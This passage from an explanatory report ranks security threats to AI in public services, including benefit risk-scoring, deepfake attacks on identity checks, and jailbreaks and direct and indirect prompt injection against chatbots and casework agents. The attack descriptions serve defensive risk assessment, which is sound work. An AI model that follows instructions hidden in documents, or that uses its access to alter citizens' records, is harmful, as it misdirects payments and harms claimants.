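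Once the model counts every payment, the council can make lying unprofitable by lowering the limit. If a claimant stands to gain £400 and the penalty is £2 for every £1 hidden, nobody profits from hiding more than £200. If the council pays only people who score below 2,000, anyone over the real limit would have to hide more than £200 to be paid. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that add up weighted facts. Under its assumptions, the best such model is the ordinary classifier with its threshold moved.

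The lower limit also excludes some honest people. A woman with an income of £2,050 is entitled to the grant, but the council would refuse her unless she hid just over £50 of it, at an expected cost of about £100. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that deserving people would have to bear to be accepted. If half the entitled claimants were in her position and the rest scored below 2,000, the burden would be £50 a person. The limit is meant to deter lying, but it would give her a reason to lie because she would gain £300 by doing so.

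Random checks are a better way to deter lying. If the council checked twice as many claims against employers' records and the expected penalty rose to £4 per £1 hidden, Tom's lie would cost him £440, more than he would gain. The most anyone could profitably hide would fall to £100, so the council could raise its limit to £2,100 and pay the woman with £2,050. The checks take staff time and delay some honest claims, but they spread that burden at random instead of putting it all on people near the limit.

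People also differ in how easily they can change their inputs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) studies such differences between groups and mentions the test-preparation industry around the SAT, a US university entrance exam. In the council's original model, a self-employed builder could easily split a payment, while an employee with a single redundancy payment probably could not.

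### Faces and documents in identity checks

*Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), testimony from the US government's audit office, describes how a remote identity check typically works. The system first works out which person the applicant claims to be. It then checks that the identity document looks genuine. Finally, it compares a selfie with the photo on the document and sends a code to the applicant's phone. An impostor must therefore evade at least two classifiers, one for the document and one for the face.

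An impostor can attack the face check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor holds something up to the camera, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In a video injection attack, software called a virtual camera feeds a prepared recording into the system in place of the camera's picture, as CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes. Video injection is unrelated to prompt injection. The recording may be a genuine video stolen from the victim. In that case the face matches, and the system has to detect that no live person is present, which is called liveness detection.

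The clearest evidence that such attacks reach public services comes from Brazil. In May 2025, police acted against a gang that had used deepfakes, simulated videos and realistic masks to get into about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the government's login service (Correio Braziliense, *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, 2025). Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) reported that the fakes blinked, smiled and turned their heads on request. The gang took money owed to other people and got loans approved in those people's names through the government's benefits app.

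The American evidence is less specific. Cruz Cain reports that suspected fraudulent accounts had passed the identity checks of Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, by May 2025. Its anti-fraud team found signs of fraud in all the accounts it investigated. Fraudsters may have needed only stolen personal details to create the accounts, so the case is not evidence of deepfakes. CyberSec24 also cites a 165% rise in deepfake detections in a year. But that figure comes from Entrust, which sells identity checks, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

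No official figures seem to exist on how often people send AI-altered documents with benefit claims. The best available evidence is on identity documents, which are probably easier to check than payslips or tenancy agreements because they have standard layouts and security features. For a payslip, a department can get the wage from the employer or the tax authority instead of judging the image. Their records are far harder to fake.

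### How often the checks fail

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products in 2025 and published the results without naming the companies, though some identified themselves. The table shows some of the results, as reported by Biometric Update in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and, for document checks, *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Active liveness systems ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones do not.

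| Product | Attacks or forgeries accepted | Honest people or genuine documents refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive liveness | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia, active liveness | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed active liveness system | 0% | About 6% |
| Unnamed document checker | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Another unnamed document checker | Over 10% | Over 97% |

Paravision's product was the only one of 12 passive systems to stop enough attacks to meet the department's minimum standard. Three of the six active systems met it. Only two of the seven document checkers met the standard for stopping forgeries, which DHS investigators helped to supply. Accounts of the document sample differ. Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink, which sells document checks, mentions more than 2,000 documents from 24 states in *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026).

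These liveness results come from tests of presentation attacks, so they are weak evidence about injected video. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that in September 2026 DHS was expanding its tests to target deepfakes and AI-generated documents.

An impostor with a large collection of stolen identities can also pick the ones closest to their own age, sex and ethnicity. In the DHS tests of selfie matching, the median system wrongly matched pairs of people with similar demographics about 11 times as often as random pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

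Repeated attempts also help an impostor. If a liveness check accepts 3.3% of attacks, someone who made 38 independent attempts, as many as the Spanish suspect, would have a 72% chance of passing it at least once. Adding a document check that accepts 5.7% of forgeries, roughly the rate of the second-best product for stopping them, would cut this to 7%. That figure assumes that passing one check does not make passing the other more likely, but a skilled forger is probably good at both. Even if the checks were independent, a gang that tried 1,000 stolen identities would have an 85% chance of passing both checks at least once.

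Deepfake detectors could add another check, but there is little public evidence of how well they work in practice. CEPIC's *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026), a trade body's summary of a government-commissioned report, says that detectors' accuracy often drops significantly outside controlled tests. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a scheme to evaluate detectors, whose partners include HMRC, the tax authority. A department buying a detector before the scheme's results are out should test it on images from its own applicants' phones.

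### Honest people refused

Suppose 100,000 people sign up for a service and 1,000 of them are impostors. A liveness check with Idemia's error rates would stop 967 impostors and refuse 4,752 honest people, about five for every impostor stopped. A certified product may have a much worse ratio. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* explains that a widely used certification test allows no successful attacks but often lets a product refuse up to 15% of honest users. The point is fair, although Paravision did well in the DHS tests and has an interest in promoting them.

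Refusal rates differ between products and between groups of users. A US government study of five identity-checking products, with nearly 4,000 volunteers, found that one wrongly refused 53.1% of people, plus or minus 8.2 points, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. Another refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). Paravision reports that the DHS tests also found higher error rates among older users for some active systems.

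Letting people try again would prevent fewer wrongful refusals than the error rates for a single attempt suggest, because honest people's failures are not independent. If they were, allowing three attempts would cut the share of honest people refused from 4.8% to about 0.01%, while raising an impostor's chance of being accepted from 3.3% to 9.6%. But in an earlier round of DHS tests, error rates varied considerably with the model of phone, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, and someone who fails because of an old phone will probably fail again.

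A limit on attempts per identity would have done little against the Spanish suspect, who allegedly made 38 attempts using 30 identities and so must have used at least 22 of them only once. A limit per device works better against someone with one phone, but the suspect had 24 devices and more than 320 phone lines. A device limit would also lock out families who share a phone and people who apply from a library computer.

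Anyone the software refuses needs another way to prove who they are, such as showing the document to trained staff in person. Impostors can try that too, but each attempt requires them to travel with a physical forgery and risk arrest at the counter. Honest people also have to travel, which is easy for someone who lives near an office but may be too much for someone who is housebound.

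## How threats are ranked for services that citizens depend on

No public body can defend equally well against every attack, because money spent on a better face check can't be spent on a second login step for staff. Teams therefore rank threats by likelihood and impact. Likelihood is how often they expect an attack to succeed in a given period, usually a year. Impact is the harm one success would do. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) requires every threat model to rate both.

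Priority, the order in which a team deals with threats, depends on the size of each risk, what the remedy costs and how well it works. A small risk that takes an afternoon to remove may therefore come before a large one that nobody can afford to reduce.

The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* advise teams to judge impact by what would happen to the whole system if the model failed or its error rate suddenly rose. For a risk-scoring model, the impact depends on the kind of error. Wrongly scoring every claim as safe would let fraudsters collect payments, while wrongly flagging every claim would overwhelm staff and make honest people wait weeks for their money. The NCSC adds that teams need another way to notice the problem, because they cannot rely on the model to report its own errors.

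### The risk matrix and Cox's objection

Many organisations rank threats with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The team puts each threat in a cell, and the cell's colour gives the rating. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, attributes the popularity of risk matrices to their ease of use and intuitive appeal.

A matrix can put threats in the wrong order. Suppose that in a simple matrix, likelihood is high if it exceeds 50% a year and harm is high if it exceeds £500,000. A threat is red if both are high, amber if one is and green if neither is. The figures below are invented.

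| Threat | Chance in a year | Harm | Rating | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of requests | 90% | £100,000 | Amber | £90,000 |
| Theft of a case database | 10% | £900,000 | Amber | £90,000 |
| Fraud through a supplier's account | 40% | £400,000 | Green | £160,000 |

The supplier fraud has the largest expected harm but the lowest rating. The matrix therefore ranks it wrongly against both other threats, while a coin toss would get one of the two comparisons right on average.

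*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more likely threats tend to do less harm. A matrix can make ranking errors even when the two are unrelated, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof. A negative correlation is plausible in security, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events and so make them rarer.

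Adding cells to a risk matrix makes ranking errors smaller, but threats on either side of a cell boundary can still end up in the wrong order. Cox found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings. One official might call a late benefit payment minor because the department will pay it within a week, while another calls it severe because the claimant has no money for food until then.

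### Ranges instead of colours

An alternative is to estimate the expected harm directly:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so the team gives each one a range. Suppose an office expects 100 to 1,000 letters containing hidden instructions each year, thinks 0.1% to 1% of them will work, and estimates the harm from each success at £100 to £1,000. Multiplying the three low figures gives an expected harm of £10 a year, and multiplying the three high ones gives £10,000.

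That thousandfold range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Each range spans one power of ten. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range spans √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73 powers of ten. That is a factor of 54, from about £43 to £2,300.

A threat with a range of £20,000 to £50,000 would clearly rank higher than this one. If the ranges overlapped, the team would know which estimate to improve. The team couldn't tell this from a matrix, because it shows only colours and not the guesses behind them.

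Ranking threats by expected harm in pounds can make guesses look more reliable than they are. It also gives the same rank to a certain loss of £1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million, though a small council might reasonably fear the second more. Some harms have no sensible price, such as revealing the address of someone who is hiding from a violent partner. A team can list those separately, with the number of people affected, so that a large number of minor nuisances does not outrank them.

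### A published score for attacks on machine learning

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a more automated method. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system and one chosen attacker, and the software gives each attack a score:

score = 10 × likelihood × impact

An attack's likelihood combines its feasibility with its success rate. Feasibility depends on whether the attacker has what the attack needs, such as a way to alter the training data or see the model's scores. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems.

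One test case was a model that decides which product reviews an online shop shows first. For an attacker posing as a buyer, the highest-ranked attack, with a score of 5.98, was to submit many versions of a review and watch where each one appeared. Retraining the model to resist such attacks would cut that score to 1.80, by the method's own estimate, and attacks that slow the system down would then rank highest.

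Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems. They showed the highest-ranked attacks to the developers who had filled in the questionnaires and asked whether they agreed. Three experts then discussed the results as a group and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This is encouraging, but people often agree with a plausible list they are shown. The evaluation also does not test reliability, meaning whether different people scoring the same system separately would give similar answers. A department can test this itself by asking two colleagues to rank the same ten threats without conferring.

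The paper's impact formula also appears to contain a misprint. According to the text, the impact score rises with the severity of the harm, but the printed formula multiplies together terms of the form (1 − severity). A single harm with a severity of 0.9 would therefore get an impact of 0.1, and a tool built from the formula would rank the worst attacks last. Subtracting the product from 1 would give the intended 0.9.

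The method is also less suited to services that process text, because 56% of the publications behind its success rates are about computer vision. A language model extracted the figures from these publications, with an average accuracy score of 0.8 in a check of 50 records. The method covers only attacks on machine learning, so its rankings omit threats such as stolen passwords, however likely they are.

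### What is different about public services

A chatbot outage does more harm at a benefits office than at a shop. The shop loses some sales because its customers can buy elsewhere, but claimants have nowhere else to take their claim.

A public service cannot choose its users. A bank can close the account of a customer who keeps attacking its systems, but a department that blocks someone from its chatbot still owes them any benefit they are entitled to and has to read their letters. Banning attackers therefore prevents fewer attempts than it would in a business.

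Mistakes also affect legal entitlements, so a ranking based only on the department's losses would count a wrongful refusal as a benefit. If a fraudster gets an advance of £570, the state loses £570. If a model wrongly leads staff to refuse the same advance to an honest claimant, the department records a saving, while the claimant may miss a rent payment and have to challenge the decision.

Departments hold sensitive records about many people, who usually had to provide them to get help. The harm from one break-in grows with the number of records that a single login can reach, and the people affected cannot move their data to a more careful organisation.

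Finally, the defences can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Government Digital Service's *Secure by Design Principles* ask for security controls that "minimise friction for users", and the harm that friction causes belongs in the calculation. In the example in the previous section, a face check on 100,000 people stopped 967 impostors and refused 4,752 honest applicants. If each impostor would have taken £570, the check saved about £551,000. But if more than about one in five of the refused applicants gave up on a £570 payment they were entitled to, together they would lose more than that. A department cannot tell whether its check does more good than harm unless it follows up refusals.

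### When a model can change records

A million questions would include about 19,000 jailbreak attempts at the rate the Government Digital Service saw in its GOV.UK Chat pilots. None of the attempts in the pilots worked, but if we assume that 0.1% would, about 19 would succeed.

The harm from those 19 successes depends on what the model can do. The amounts per success below are invented.

| What the model can do | Harm per success | Harm from 19 successes |
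|---|---|---|
| Only answer questions | £20 of staff time | £380 |
| Change the user's own record | £1,000 wrongly paid | £19,000 |
| Change anyone's record | £100,000 (100 claims at £1,000) | £1.9 million |

Developers would have to cut the attack success rate by a factor of 5,000, to one in five million, to bring the last figure down to £380 by making the model harder to fool. Limiting the agent to the user's own record immediately cuts the harm by a factor of 100, whatever the model does.

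The estimate of jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat is probably a poor guide to how many attempts an agent would face. Many of the people who tried to jailbreak the chatbot may have wanted a funny screenshot. An agent that could change payments would attract people who wanted money, and they might be fewer, more skilled and more persistent.

For a chatbot that only answers questions, ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem than jailbreaks. GDS's latest accuracy score was 90%, so about 100,000 in every million answers would fall short of its standard. Many of those would only be incomplete, but if even 1% of the 100,000 misled someone about a deadline or an entitlement, that would be 1,000 people, compared with 19 successful jailbreaks.

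Some people in the chatbot pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information. GDS is working on a way to pass users to a department's support staff within the same interface. This would connect the chatbot to departmental systems even before it could take actions in them.

Governments are already testing agents, such as GDS's pilot for young jobseekers and Ukraine's Diia.AI. Neither government has said that its agent changes bank details, so the last row of the table is a reason to design the next version carefully, not an estimate of the harm from either agent.

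### The four services compared

The table below ranks the attacks by expected harm, with 1 being the highest. It assumes that the chatbot reads only official guidance, that the letter-reading assistant uses an LLM, and that the casework agent can change only the signed-in citizen's own records. A dash means the attack has no realistic route under these assumptions.

| Attack or weakness | Information chatbot | Letter-reading assistant | Risk-scoring model | Casework agent |
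|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaks from stored data or suppliers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Faulty permissions or identity checks | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Flooding and running up bills | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Direct prompt injection and jailbreaks | 5 | – | – | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 7 | 2 | – | 6 |
| False documents that the model looks up | 6 | – | – | 8 |
| Poisoned training data | 8 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
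| Evasion, including false details and forged documents | – | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Model extraction and theft | 9 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Membership inference and memorised text | – | 8 | 7 | – |

The lower ranks are rough judgements, and neighbouring ones could easily swap. The top two in each column rest on the estimates below, which are invented except for DWP's 25,000 scanned documents a day and its 1.4 million advances a year of about £570 each. A department should replace the invented ones with its own figures.

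| Service | Threat | Successes a year | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information chatbot | Leak of stored conversations | 0.01 | £1 million (200,000 people at £5) | £10,000 |
| Information chatbot | Stolen staff password | 0.05 | £50,000 (10,000 people at £5) | £2,500 |
| Letter-reading assistant | Leak of stored letters | 0.01 | £10 million (1 million people at £10) | £100,000 |
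| Letter-reading assistant | Indirect prompt injection | 6.5 | £2,000 | £13,000 |
| Risk-scoring model | False details on claims | 7,000 | £570 | £4 million |
| Risk-scoring model | Leak of stored claims | 0.01 | £20 million (1 million people at £20) | £200,000 |
| Casework agent | Citizen's stolen password | 250 | £1,000 | £250,000 |
| Casework agent | Faulty identity check | 0.02 | £10 million (10,000 accounts at £1,000) | £200,000 |

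For an information chatbot, leaks rank first because a year of conversations is stored in one place, and badly configured storage has caused the largest known exposures of chats. Stolen staff passwords rank second because a thief could use them to read conversations without attacking the model. They would rank first if one login gave access to more than 40,000 people's conversations instead of 10,000.

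For the letter-reading assistant, a leak ranks first because it would expose medical and financial details about people who had no choice but to send them. Prompt injection ranks second because anyone can post a letter, and litigants have already tried hidden instructions on courts. The estimate of 6.5 successful injections a year assumes 260 working days, a hidden instruction in one letter in 10,000 and a 1% success rate. The £2,000 is the estimated harm from an instruction that moves somebody else's urgent letter down the queue. If the department deleted its copies after a month instead of a year, the expected harm from a leak would fall to about £8,300 and prompt injection would rank first. If a separate model read each letter, an instruction could affect only its own letter, and prompt injection would drop several places.

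For the risk-scoring model, false details rank first because claimants fill in the form themselves and gain directly if the model accepts what they enter. The estimate assumes that 1% of requests for an advance are fraudulent and that half of those get through. Data leaks rank second because the department holds the bank details and incomes of everyone who has claimed. This ranking is the most robust of the four, since it would take a twentyfold change to reverse it, but a different value judgement could produce that change. A department that put the harm to each exposed person at more than £400, instead of £20, would rank leaks first.

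**Casework agent.** A thief with a citizen's password can do whatever that citizen can, and limits on the model do not prevent this. The estimate assumes that thieves sign in to 500 accounts a year and succeed in half of them. A faulty identity check is much rarer, but it can open every account until someone notices, as in the Instagram case. The two threats rank so closely that raising the estimated chance of such a fault from 2% to 3% a year would reverse their order.

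The agent's ranking depends more on whose claims it can change. If it could change anyone's claim, direct prompt injection would move to first place at £1.9 million. Indirect injection would come second at £1 million, assuming 1,000 planted documents a year, a 1% success rate and 100 claims affected by each successful attack. The permissions the department gives a casework agent therefore determine whether prompt injection is a mid-ranked threat or the worst one.

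### From a ranking to a budget

Cox (2009) showed in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a ranked list until the money runs out can fail to bring the most benefit when the effects of different measures are uncertain and correlated, which they often are. For example, two filters for hidden instructions may both fail against the same new wording.

Ranking measures by the harm each would prevent on its own can mislead a team when the measures overlap. Suppose a department can afford two of three measures. One filter would prevent £60,000 of harm a year, another would prevent £55,000, and a second login step would prevent £30,000. The two filters rank highest, but if they mostly catch the same letters, together they might prevent only £65,000. The first filter and the login step would prevent £90,000. The team should therefore compare combinations of measures, which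 takes little extra work when there are only a few.

Some measures help against several threats at once. Limiting what a casework agent can change, for example, reduces the harm from prompt injection, false documents and poisoned training data. Scoring each threat separately would undervalue this measure.

### Duties that apply whatever the score

A team cannot always drop a threat just because it scored low. Three sets of rules apply, although each leaves more to judgement than its wording first suggests.

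The EU's AI Act sets the most specific duties, for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their defences must suit the circumstances and the risks and, "where appropriate", cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A provider would therefore need a reason to omit defences against one of these attacks, and a low score might be part of that reason. The article does not name prompt injection, but its phrase for evasion, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", seems broad enough to include it.

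These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments in *AI Act Documents* set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover

High-risk systems in service before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A department that launches a high-risk system in 2027 could therefore have about three years before Article 15 applies to it.

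It is also unclear what compliance will involve. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., found shortcomings in the provisions and potential difficulties in applying them. Official technical standards should help, since the law presumes that a system that follows them complies. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published so far, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines for the set in April and August 2025.

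The European standards body ETSI sets a broader baseline in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It requires developers and operators to analyse threats, design systems to withstand attacks and log what the system and its users do. It recommends that their threat models cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference. Operators weigh cost and other considerations when choosing controls, so they may accept a threat that they have analysed.

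ETSI is stricter about permissions. An AI system that connects to other systems must have only the permissions it needs to function, and the risk of those permissions must be assessed. A department following the standard could not give a casework agent access to every claim for convenience, even if it ranked prompt injection among its lowest threats. ETSI's requirements bind a department only if a law, policy or contract adopts them, so buyers who want them should write them into the contract.

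UK central government departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow the Secure by Design principles, including for AI services. *Questions about Secure by Design*, from the Government Digital Service (GDS), recommends the activities that support these principles, including threat modelling, but does not require them. Officials check compliance when a project asks for approval to spend money, and the project must show a "high" confidence rating in a self-assessment. A project that falls short may have to wait for its funding, but GDS says it does not intend to halt projects that need to improve.

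Secure by Design does not cover services that are already running, or their routine maintenance. A department could therefore run an older risk-scoring model for years outside the policy, until it planned a significant change that needed spending approval. Councils and other public bodies outside central government can choose whether to adopt the policy.
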